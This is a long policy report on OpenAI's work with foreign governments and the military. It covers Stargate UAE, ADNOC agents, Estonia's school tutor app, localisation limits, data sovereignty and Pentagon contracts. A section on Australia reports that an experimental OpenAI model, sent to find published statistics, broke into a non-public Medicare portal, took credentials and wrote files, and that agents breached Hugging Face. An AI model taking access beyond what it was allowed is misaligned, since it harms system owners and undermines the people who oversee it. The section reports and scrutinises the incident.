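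In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centres across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

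Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with added protection, but the other four gigawatts would probably go to a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, and extra backup power and cooling. They might also store the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 replied that work was going as planned and the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect cost and timing.

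Spreading the project across sites makes it harder to destroy but more expensive, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup generators, cooling and guards. It also makes large training runs, which work best when the chips sit close together, less efficient, but it affects inference much less. OpenAI may lose little from this, since it intends to keep the most advanced infrastructure in the United States.

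The threat of attack also weakens a common argument for building in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon", won by the side with the most total capacity, and calls for the United States to expand abroad to stay ahead. But a gigawatt near an American air base is worth less to the coalition than a gigawatt in Texas if it is likely to go offline in a war. OpenAI's security paper concentrated on model theft, and encryption does not protect a data center from missiles. If a site were lost, OpenAI would still have copies of the model elsewhere and could send some users' questions to other countries, but a government that insists on keeping its data at home would have fewer alternatives.

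Emirati officials now plan for this. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, wants protection to extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). But storing military data at the sites would make it harder to argue that they are purely civilian.

### The November 2026 agreements

Altman returned to Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, when OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organisations announced four agreements. The most prominent was with G42 and ADNOC, the state oil company. ADNOC will be the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision).

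ADNOC will start with two uses, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. In the first, the system will combine geological, engineering and economic studies that specialists now do one after another, and draw up a development plan for a whole oilfield. ADNOC expects this to take hours instead of months. In the second, agents will continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and margins to estimate the value of each barrel still underground. ADNOC says people will keep control of important decisions. The agreement also covers staff training and cybersecurity through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue initiative, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). ADNOC had already given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees.

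The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the other three agreements. Abu Dhabi's government will convert some of its rules into a format that AI can read, so that it can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot on food imports is already running. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years promoting OpenAI's technology in government, business and education.

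ADNOC's models will run on chips in the UAE, as the food-import pilot already does. This does not show that Stargate UAE is working, because G42 could run the models at another site.

Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026) reports that the official statement gave no sums for any of the contracts. OpenAI was also trying to raise billions of dollars from Emirati state investors at the time. One was MGX, already a shareholder in Stargate. The US government has said it intends to review MGX's chip applications favourably. The UAE is therefore OpenAI's host, its customer and a source of its capital, and OpenAI would risk all three relationships if it had to restrict how the Emirati government used its models.

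### The case for the partnership

Defenders of the deal can point to G42, the UAE's leading AI company. It depended on Huawei in 2023, but American pressure and the prospect of American chips persuaded it to change suppliers. Reuters reports that the UAE has since agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for advanced US technology. The UAE's ambassador says that it is "all in on American tech" and "not hedging". Defenders can argue that the UAE's government is rich and determined to build AI, so an American refusal in 2025 would have given it a reason to go back to China without making the country more democratic.

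Supplying the technology also gives the supplier leverage over the customer. OpenAI has no such leverage over a state that buys a Chinese system or runs an open model on its own machines. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle operate the computers, so they can refuse a user or withdraw a model. Nvidia cannot cut off a user in this way once it has sold a chip. Under American law, G42 must also obtain renewed approval in April 2027, long before the partners finish the campus, and it can lose its access if it breaks the rules.

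There is also a humanitarian argument. People in the UAE did not choose their form of government, and withholding ChatGPT would punish them for it. The site could also serve users in Africa and India, where faster and cheaper AI might do a lot of good. If the mission is to benefit all of humanity, it would be odd to exclude everyone who lives under an authoritarian government.

### The case against it

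Critics reply by citing OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI, which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Human rights groups have long accused the UAE of imprisoning peaceful critics and spying on dissidents. These accusations concern the state's record, not OpenAI's models, but they describe conduct that democratic AI is supposed to prevent. Powerful language models could make that conduct easier, because a security service that can already collect people's messages still needs staff to read them, and a model can read millions.

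The deal's structure makes this worse because the national security adviser, who would oversee any such work, also controls the company that builds the site. Oracle's Larry Ellison promised that the platform would let every government agency "connect their data to the world's most advanced AI models". In a democracy, courts, journalists and opposition parties might expose misuse of such a system. Emirati residents have far weaker protection, so they depend on OpenAI to notice misuse and act against an important customer.

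Critics also worry about the precedent. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first of many partnerships in a "democratically powered AI network". Having accepted a monarchy as the first member, OpenAI cannot easily reject another authoritarian government because of its political system. Kazakhstan has since joined the education scheme. Supporters also see a precedent, and the Middle East Institute wants the Gulf to be a model for other regions.

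The defence is much stronger on China than on democracy. The conditions Washington reportedly obtained all protect American interests: fewer Chinese ties, secure chips and money for American data centres. None is known to protect Emirati dissidents. Even on China, the deal deserves only part of the credit, because G42 had announced its break with Chinese suppliers seventeen months before Stargate UAE, though the deal may have made a return to them less likely.

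The claim that engagement brings influence also depends on someone being willing to use that influence. So far, access has become easier as the UAE has become more useful to the United States in a war. That is a reasonable way to treat a military partner, but it gives the Emirati government no reason to treat its critics better. The humanitarian argument is the best of the three, but it supports giving ordinary people ChatGPT more clearly than it supports connecting every government agency. OpenAI could have offered ChatGPT to the public without connecting the agencies.

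### Partners that "may not fit neatly"

In July 2026, fourteen months after announcing the deal, OpenAI addressed the problem directly in its National Security Principles. It acknowledged that some of America's important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". A shared strategic interest can count in such a partner's favour, but OpenAI will not treat it as sufficient. OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, respect for human rights, meaningful oversight, the strength of the country's legal and accountability frameworks, and the particular risks of the proposed use.

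This test allows OpenAI to work with the UAE. It does not require a partner to hold free elections, reach a minimum score on any index or improve over time. The six factors have no stated weights, so OpenAI could conclude that a low-risk use outweighs a poor human rights record. But OpenAI could not properly approve a partner only because Washington considers it an ally. The bureau's reasons for easing chip controls concern only military cooperation and the control of technology, so they would have failed this test if they had been OpenAI's whole case for working with an Emirati security agency.

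The principles cover national security and law enforcement. They do not appear to cover an oil company's forecasts, a food-import permit, a citizen's chatbot or the construction of a data centre, so they probably did not apply to the decision to build Stargate UAE. They would matter if the Emirati armed forces, police or intelligence services wanted to use OpenAI's models there.

If the UAE's air force wanted help analysing Iranian drone attacks, OpenAI could agree, since it does not rule out military operations as long as people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. OpenAI's ban on "mass domestic surveillance" applies to every partner and should prevent the police from using a model to read residents' messages and list the people who criticise the government.

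But the ban's wording leaves room for argument. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for "the lawful exercise of rights". Both phrases refer to law without specifying whose. If a decree authorises the monitoring and sets some limits, an official could claim that it is neither unauthorised nor unconstrained. If criticising the government is a crime, the official could claim that the critic was not exercising a right lawfully. OpenAI could cite international human rights standards in response, and its principles do forbid helping with gross violations of human rights. A safer policy would state that local law cannot make a banned use acceptable.

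Another passage may be harder for the UAE to satisfy. OpenAI writes that powerful systems should not go where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". It leaves many decisions about force and privacy to governments accountable to their publics, and says that it is not the right body to oversee them. If a government is not accountable in that way, either someone else must provide the oversight or OpenAI should refuse. A strict reading would exclude most sensitive work for Emirati security agencies, though a loose one would allow it if the government appointed an inspector.

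### What outsiders can check

Some of the safeguards are public, but most of the evidence about whether they work is not.

| Safeguard | What is public | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| US approval to receive chips | The list of approved recipients and G42's expiry date | Where each chip is and who uses it |
| Security conditions on G42's 2025 licence | That the conditions exist and Washington monitors them | What they require and whether G42 complies |
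| The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China | Officials' statements and press reports | Whether all such ties have ended |
| OpenAI's review of security partners | The factors it considers | How it weighs them in a particular case |
| OpenAI's banned uses | The list of bans | Contract terms, usage logs and refusals |

The Commerce Department described the conditions on G42's licence only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute recommended in January 2026 that the department publish them, and the July rule does not specify them. Publishing them would help other companies that want to qualify and let outsiders judge how rigorous the conditions are. Some details, such as the layout of a site's defences, should stay secret in a country under missile attack.

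OpenAI's own decisions are even harder to follow. It compares its system to the common law, in which past cases gradually clarify the rules. But courts publish their judgments, whereas OpenAI promises to share the lessons of its cases "with the company" and to announce any resulting changes to the principles. The public might never know whether it had granted or refused an Emirati request for surveillance software. OpenAI could disclose a good deal without endangering anyone, such as how many requests it refuses from each country and why.

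## ChatGPT in public services, and the question of dependence

Most of OpenAI's partners have nothing like the site in Abu Dhabi, and many want something much cheaper, such as ChatGPT for schools and ministries, training for officials or help for start-ups. None of this needs a new data centre, because OpenAI can answer users' questions on machines it already rents. A small country can have such a service running within a year, but it may come to rely on a model that a foreign company owns and can change.

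### Estonia's secondary schools

On 25 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that every secondary school student and teacher in Estonia would get ChatGPT Edu, its education version of ChatGPT, starting with the 10th and 11th grades by September. The announcement came ten weeks before OpenAI for Countries began, and the project is now part of that programme.

The AI Leap foundation runs the project. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. It cost €4 million, which the education ministry and private partners split equally. Teachers received free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026, four months past the date OpenAI had given, because schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching until Estonia amended its law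 in December.

The students' app, ITI, runs on ChatGPT but behaves differently. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. OpenAI built it with researchers at the University of Tartu. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the team keeps testing the app against them.

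Many students find the app annoying. By March 2026, 7,700 had opened accounts and just under half of them, or about 3,700, used it each week. In *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, the foundation's head, Visak, put the number of accounts at about 12,500 by August, but only 4,000 to 5,700 students had used the app in any month that spring, and they rated it 3.07 out of 5. In the next school year, about 3,200 students used it each week, or one in six of those with a licence, according to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*. Weekly use had not grown, even though the foundation had by then opened the app to final-year and vocational students. The foundation considers the figure solid for a trial.

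The students' main complaint is that the app asks too many questions. The journalist who interviewed Visak for ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential* had asked it for the pen names of the writer Eduard Vilde, and it responded by asking why. Visak conceded that some questions should be answered directly.

Teachers have adopted AI more readily. The number of weekly users among them more than doubled, to 3,523 by March. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers in a spring survey had used AI at work, mostly ChatGPT. In another study, in late 2024, 47% of teachers had never used AI at work. The spring survey came from AI Leap's teacher programme, so it may over-represent enthusiasts. Some of the rise would probably have happened without AI Leap.

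Nobody yet knows whether students learn more. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using tests and chat logs. Visak expects the first substantial answers at the end of 2026. More than 9,000 students are taking part in the Tartu research. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, so it matters that a Tartu scientist, Jaan Aru, leads the study. In Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, Aru argues that students learn more from a tool that makes them think step by step, even if they prefer another.

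The result may be hard to interpret. Suppose the app raises regular users' test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for a school programme, but only one student in six uses it regularly. If the researchers compare everyone who was offered the app with everyone who was not, the average difference would be 0.05. Many students without the app will also use ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial may measure whether ITI is better than ChatGPT rather than whether AI helps students learn.

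Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Course sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than sections of the same course without it, and their students took much less part in the course's online activities. The students were older than Estonia's and the tutor was different, so the result does not predict Estonia's, but it is a reason for caution.

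### Other services

Estonia gave ChatGPT to every upper secondary school at once. OpenAI (2026) wrote that in other countries, access for high-school students begins with small pilots. The Chile agreement includes training for officials, which creates less dependence than a daily service because people who learn to check ChatGPT's answers can use the same skill with a competing product. A start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's models would need to do more work to switch.

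OpenAI has also been exploring a water-disaster warning system with South Korea's water authority. The system would work in real time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. The authority could test it on past storms before relying on it, whereas the Estonian researchers need months to measure learning. But a flood warning that fails for an hour could kill people, while a school can teach without its app for a week. The water authority would therefore need a backup that does not depend on OpenAI.

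### What a government may change in the model

In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak explains that students use AI tools like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal troubles. Estonia therefore asked for more than a translation. It wants the app to give distressed students the local emergency number, 112, instead of 911, along with the names of Estonian support services.

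OpenAI set out how far such changes can go in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which it published on 6 February. A localised model can use local languages and accents, follow local laws, reflect cultural norms and draw on the national curriculum. The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Its "red-line principles" apply to every use of the models, including those under the country programme:

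- OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance.
- It will not allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine people's autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life.
- It will protect people's privacy when they use AI.

OpenAI also makes promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI omits information because of a legal requirement, it will state the type of information and the reason in each response, without revealing the content. It will label anything it adds in the same way.

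In 2023, OpenAI asked the public whether an AI system's answers on women's rights should change with the user's country. Under the 2026 policy, ChatGPT may change its tone from country to country, but not the facts it gives.

### A law against insulting the president

Suppose a partner country makes it a crime to insult the president, and its government asks OpenAI to apply the law in ChatGPT. The table shows how OpenAI's rules would probably apply to four requests.

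| The government asks ChatGPT to | Probable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out insults to the president | Allowed, with a notice | OpenAI may omit content for legal reasons if it tells the user |
| Add the president's reply to criticism | Allowed, with a label | OpenAI must identify added content |
| State that a documented scandal never happened | Refused | Localisation may not change the facts |
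| Report users who ask about the scandal | Refused | The red lines cover persecution, mass surveillance and privacy |

In a fifth, harder case, the government might ask ChatGPT to leave out the scandal, arguing that any mention of it insults the president. The rule on legal omissions appears to allow this as long as the user sees a notice. But the rule on objectivity appears to forbid it, because omitting the main scandal changes the balance of facts in an account of the president's career. If an election is a month away, hiding the scandal could also erode participation in civic life, which would cross a red line. The February announcement does not explain which rule takes priority, so OpenAI would have to decide.

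The notice would still be useful, because a user who learns that ChatGPT has removed information about a politician under a law against insults knows to look for it elsewhere. For the same reason, the government might forbid the notice too. OpenAI could then keep its promise only by breaking the law or withdrawing the service, at least on that subject.

OpenAI also limits its promise of a notice to products it offers directly to consumers. If a ministry built its own assistant on OpenAI's models to answer citizens' questions about taxes or benefits, the red lines would apply, but OpenAI has not promised that the assistant would tell users what it leaves out. The Estonian app is a borderline case because OpenAI helped build it but students get it through a foundation.

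Notices cannot reveal everything. An expert group at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, working under contract to AI Leap, identified 12 risks in the school project, including "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with Estonia's. *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom*, by the group's leader, Sutrop, describes this as a gradual effect of which examples a model keeps choosing and how it frames problems. No single answer would be wrong enough to need a label. Detecting the drift requires asking the app the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers over time. Estonia already does something similar for teaching quality with its 19 criteria, and it could extend the tests to politics and history.

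OpenAI's limits benefit citizens by reducing their government's control over the model. A state with full control could order the model to lie to citizens. OpenAI's offer of "sovereign AI" therefore cannot mean that the state decides everything.

### Four kinds of control

Control over where data is stored is the easiest kind to obtain. Estonia has no Stargate site, but Visak says the school project's data stays in Europe. According to Forbes Hrvatska's *Zašto Estonija vjeruje umjetnoj inteligenciji više nego ostatak Europe*, the agreement also keeps students' data under Estonian control and out of the training data for OpenAI's general models. Estonian law treats the chats as private correspondence, so teachers need a student's explicit consent to read them.

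American courts may be able to reach data stored in a partner country. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American law enforcement can use a warrant or subpoena to make a US technology company hand over data it controls, regardless of where the server is or who owns the building. If OpenAI runs a service in a Norwegian company's data centre and can retrieve the users' messages, an American court can order OpenAI to produce them.

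Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, calls this a "critical backdoor" in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*. The phrase is too strong, because a backdoor suggests access at will, while investigators need a legal order for particular data. Companies can also challenge an order in court, and European privacy law may forbid them to comply. But Schaake is right that OpenAI cannot promise a partner that only the partner's own courts will be able to order access to the data.

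Encryption helps only partly. If a ministry alone holds the keys to its stored records, the company cannot hand over readable copies. But a model can normally only answer a question that is unencrypted. The safest course for a ministry is to have the company delete each conversation soon after it ends, so that the company has no record to hand over.

OpenAI decides whether to replace the model behind ChatGPT, alter its behaviour or stop the service. The US government can sometimes force OpenAI's decision through sanctions or export controls.

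The price of a new licence is only part of the cost of switching supplier. The customer must also adapt and test the new model, retrain staff and move any stored work.

A partner can gain different kinds of control from a local data centre, a well-drafted contract and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

| | Where data sits | Whose courts can demand it | Who can change or withdraw the model | Cost of switching |
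|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre | In the country | Local courts, and American ones if a US company controls the data | OpenAI | Little changed, unless the state has paid for the site |
| Local contract | Where the contract requires | The same, though the contract can limit what the company keeps | OpenAI, but the contract can require notice | Lower if the contract is short and lets the customer take its data away |
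| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | Where the state chooses | Mainly local courts | The state | Lower, though adapting a new model still takes work |

A local data centre is the most expensive of the three and gives the partner the least control over the model. It brings faster answers and local investment, but a good contract could give a government more independence.

OpenAI added open-weight models to the country programme on 5 August 2025, the day it released them. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) recommends them for governments that must keep their data in the country and cannot use an outside cloud service. If a government runs the models on its own machines, OpenAI never receives the questions users ask, so no court can order OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI also cannot take the model back, because the government has its own copy. But if the government rents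 its machines from an American cloud company, it loses much of the legal protection.

A state that wants this kind of independence needs its own chips and engineers, and has to find and fix faults itself. It still depends on OpenAI or someone else to release a better model, and OpenAI does not release its most capable systems for others to run themselves.

Open weights also weaken OpenAI's safeguards. The company cannot see what a government does with a model running on its own machines, and cannot cut off access. A police force that wanted to sort through dissidents' messages would find such a model more useful than ChatGPT, because OpenAI might notice the misuse on ChatGPT. OpenAI's lack of control makes open weights attractive to careful democracies, but also risky in the hands of a repressive state. By releasing the weights, OpenAI gave up its means of enforcing the restraint on governments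 that its own definition of democratic AI calls for.

OpenAI promoted the release as a gain for the United States too. It described governments that adopt the models as building on "US-led rails" and hoped to give "swing states" a reason to choose democratic over autocratic AI. A country that uses the models does not have to obey Washington, but its engineers will get used to American tools, which may lead to further purchases.

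### Dependence on one company and one government

Schaake argues that countries that join the programme will lose skills at home and become captive to an American president's priorities. She gives two examples from early 2025. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions, though Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court. Ukrainian officials lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar while Washington was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia. She says the United States would have far more leverage over its partners if it could also switch off their AI.

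The Ukrainian example is more troubling because Ukraine was a friendly country in the middle of a war. Neither example involved AI, and the US government is not known to have cut off a member of OpenAI's programme. But a government should consider what a supplier's home state could do during a dispute, as well as what it has done so far.

Part of Schaake's argument is out of date or overstated. She wrote before OpenAI released its open-weight models. She expected OpenAI to own every layer, from the data centres to the user interface, but other companies mostly own the buildings and chips. Many of those companies are American, so a partner that depends less on OpenAI may still depend on the United States.

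OpenAI replies that few countries can develop a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and that most should instead adapt the best existing model to local needs. The Tartu ethics group's findings give this some support. AI Leap's summary of them lists 12 risks, one of which is that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than one that uses a foreign cloud. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so an Estonian developer would have few customers to spread the cost across.

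The reply is correct about building models, but it does not show that a country should rely on one company. A government that doesn't train its own model can still buy from competing suppliers, sign short contracts and use open-weight models for its most sensitive work. It may also not need a frontier model for every job, since a system two years behind the best one can still sort planning applications well.

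Estonia will soon find out how hard it is to leave OpenAI, as its agreement with the company ends in February 2027. ERR News reports that the foundation has invited bids worth up to €2 million for a service from March 2027 to August 2028. OpenAI can presumably bid again. The winner must provide at least 20,000 student and 10,000 teacher accounts, and may not train its models on the users' data.

At the maximum price, that comes to about €3.70 per account per month, including adaptation and support, compared with about $20 for a ChatGPT Plus subscription. The ethics group lists a price rise as one of the risks, but even if the price doubled, Estonia would pay only about €1.3 million more per year. Time is the greater difficulty, because a new supplier would have to take over in the middle of a school year, a few months after the call for bids, with an app that works in good Estonian and passes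 the psychologists' tests.

Estonia has prepared for the risk of dependence better than most customers could. Its teachers already use Gemini as well as ChatGPT, and its own experts wrote the criteria for a good AI tutor, which any supplier can try to meet. This is some evidence against Schaake's prediction that partners will lose their expertise, at least where local researchers help design the service.

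The foundation has less influence over the students. Many of them go back to standard ChatGPT because it answers faster. In early 2024, before the project existed, 90% of upper secondary students had already used AI for schoolwork, mostly through free commercial apps. If another company wins the contract, the government may no longer depend on OpenAI, but many students will probably keep using ChatGPT at home, where the foundation's rules on privacy and teaching do not apply.

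### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke into a government system in a partner country. OpenAI had counted Australia among its partners in January. Five months later, a model that it was still training and testing got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The main events, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* and OpenAI describe them, were:

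- **18 June:** The model gains access to non-public Medicare statistics.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training records. It had begun the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, in July.
- **10 September:** OpenAI tells the government by emailing a publicly listed address.
- **Late September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public, and OpenAI apologises on 28 September.
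- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it found a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and login credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of a public product. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's agents also used other Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

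The government learned of the Medicare breach twelve weeks after it happened and about four weeks after OpenAI found it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He called the response "not good enough". The Australian side may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

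The model got in over the public internet, as it could have in a country that had never dealt with OpenAI, so the breach does not show that buying ChatGPT makes a country less safe. Local storage, open weights or a different supplier would not have stopped it, though better website security might have.

The breach shows how much a government may have to rely on OpenAI for information. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. OpenAI holds the training records, and the week before the hearing it said it was searching them for similar incidents, using about 7,000 chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. No Australian agency could repeat that search. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and each has to take most of OpenAI's account on trust.

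Australia has set up a taskforce, is examining whether the breach broke Australian law, and is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. But it still wants investment from OpenAI and other American AI companies, which may make it harder to impose a penalty. The public hearing suggests that the government can still demand answers.

OpenAI now monitors models during training and promises to report incidents before it has all the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. Other partner governments could write a 48-hour deadline into their agreements without waiting for a new law.

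## Work with military, intelligence and security agencies

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned military use of its models. By July 2026, its rules allowed armed forces to use them in offensive operations and, subject to closer review, to help select targets. More than once between those dates, OpenAI took on work before publishing a rule that clearly allowed it.

### The end of the ban on "military and warfare"

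OpenAI's usage policies used to prohibit activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024, the company published a rewritten version that omitted "military and warfare", without announcing the change. The new policies still prohibited harming others and listed developing or using weapons as a form of harm. After The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) drew attention to the change, an OpenAI spokesperson said that a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" was easier to understand and apply.

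OpenAI also had a practical reason for the change. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop cybersecurity tools, and a spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. An exception for cyber defence would have solved that problem, but OpenAI removed the whole prohibited category.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised legality over safety, since much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military AI, expected OpenAI to support command systems and other infrastructure while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, which is roughly what the company did over the next two years.

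The old ban may have had little effect. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a *WIRED* report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was testing OpenAI's models through Microsoft as early as 2023. Microsoft resells OpenAI's technology, so a customer could use the models without a contract with OpenAI.

### Four values and a review

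On 24 October 2024, the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) explained the same day how it would choose its own work in the field. It listed four values:

- **Democratic values:** AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation.
- **Safety:** AI should protect people from harm and safeguard human rights.
- **Responsibility:** AI should serve the common good, and nobody may use it to cause harm or infringe basic rights.
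- **Accountability:** National security uses should have oversight, clear guidelines and ethical standards.

OpenAI's product policy and national security teams led a formal review of whether each proposed use complied with these values and the usage policies. Those policies still prohibited anyone from using the company's technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. The future projects OpenAI mentioned were mild, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm.

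The values are too general to decide hard cases. For example, an air-defence system protects people by destroying property, so a reviewer could cite safety in its favour and the ban on destruction against it.

### Anduril and counter-drone systems

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. Anduril (2024) said the two companies would explore how OpenAI's models, trained on Anduril's data about drone threats, could combine urgent information and reduce the burden on human operators. The systems would "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time".

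Shooting down a drone destroys property, and most people would call the equipment that does it a weapon. OpenAI could answer that its model would only help people see and assess the threat. Suchman had called that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the system that directs its fire.

Some OpenAI employees doubted that the company could limit the work to drones and asked what would prevent its use against aircraft with people on board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which cites a *Washington Post* report. Executives answered that the project was purely defensive. The employees had some reason for concern because the press release described threats from both drones and "legacy manned platforms", and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) called anti-drone systems only the initial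 focus.

Executives also argued that elected governments need advanced technology because authoritarian states will pursue military AI regardless. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. OpenAI later had the same argument over the United Arab Emirates.

### A contract with a $200 million ceiling

In June 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its work for American public agencies into one programme (OpenAI, 2025). It offers them secure versions of ChatGPT, hands-on support, advance notice of new products and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. The first new customer was the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

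OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million at the start, for work due to end in July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). A month after that award, the department announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as OpenAI (CDAO, 2025), so it had four suppliers it could make compete with one another.

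OpenAI and the department described the work differently. OpenAI wrote about administration, such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The department's announcement covered "warfighting and enterprise areas", according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the usage policies still prohibited developing or using weapons. The two descriptions are compatible if "warfighting" means planning or intelligence summaries, but by then the weapons ban covered only a small part of what a military might want AI to do.

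### The dispute with Anthropic

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Hegseth also told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He was therefore objecting to refusals built into the models as well as to restrictions in the contracts.

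OpenAI accepted the wording in February, when it made ChatGPT available to the military on GenAI.mil, a service for unclassified work. It supplied the same version that the public uses, with the standard safeguards, so the model could still refuse some requests. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had removed some of their safeguards.

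Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more to lose because Claude was already running on classified networks. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said it had asked for two exceptions to the lawful use of Claude, one for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons. It had argued in an earlier statement that such weapons could not yet match the judgment of trained troops, and offered to help make them more reliable. It later said that it did not want to take part in operational decisions and objected only to those two broad areas of use.

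The department refused. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let the department remove the company's products from its systems and stop contractors from using them in department work. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. That afternoon Altman told OpenAI's staff that a deal with the department was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026).

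OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it wanted to calm the conflict, asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not receive the label. These requests may have been sincere, but the department now had another supplier for classified work, which probably weakened Anthropic's bargaining position more than OpenAI's objections helped it.

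### The three restrictions and the published clauses

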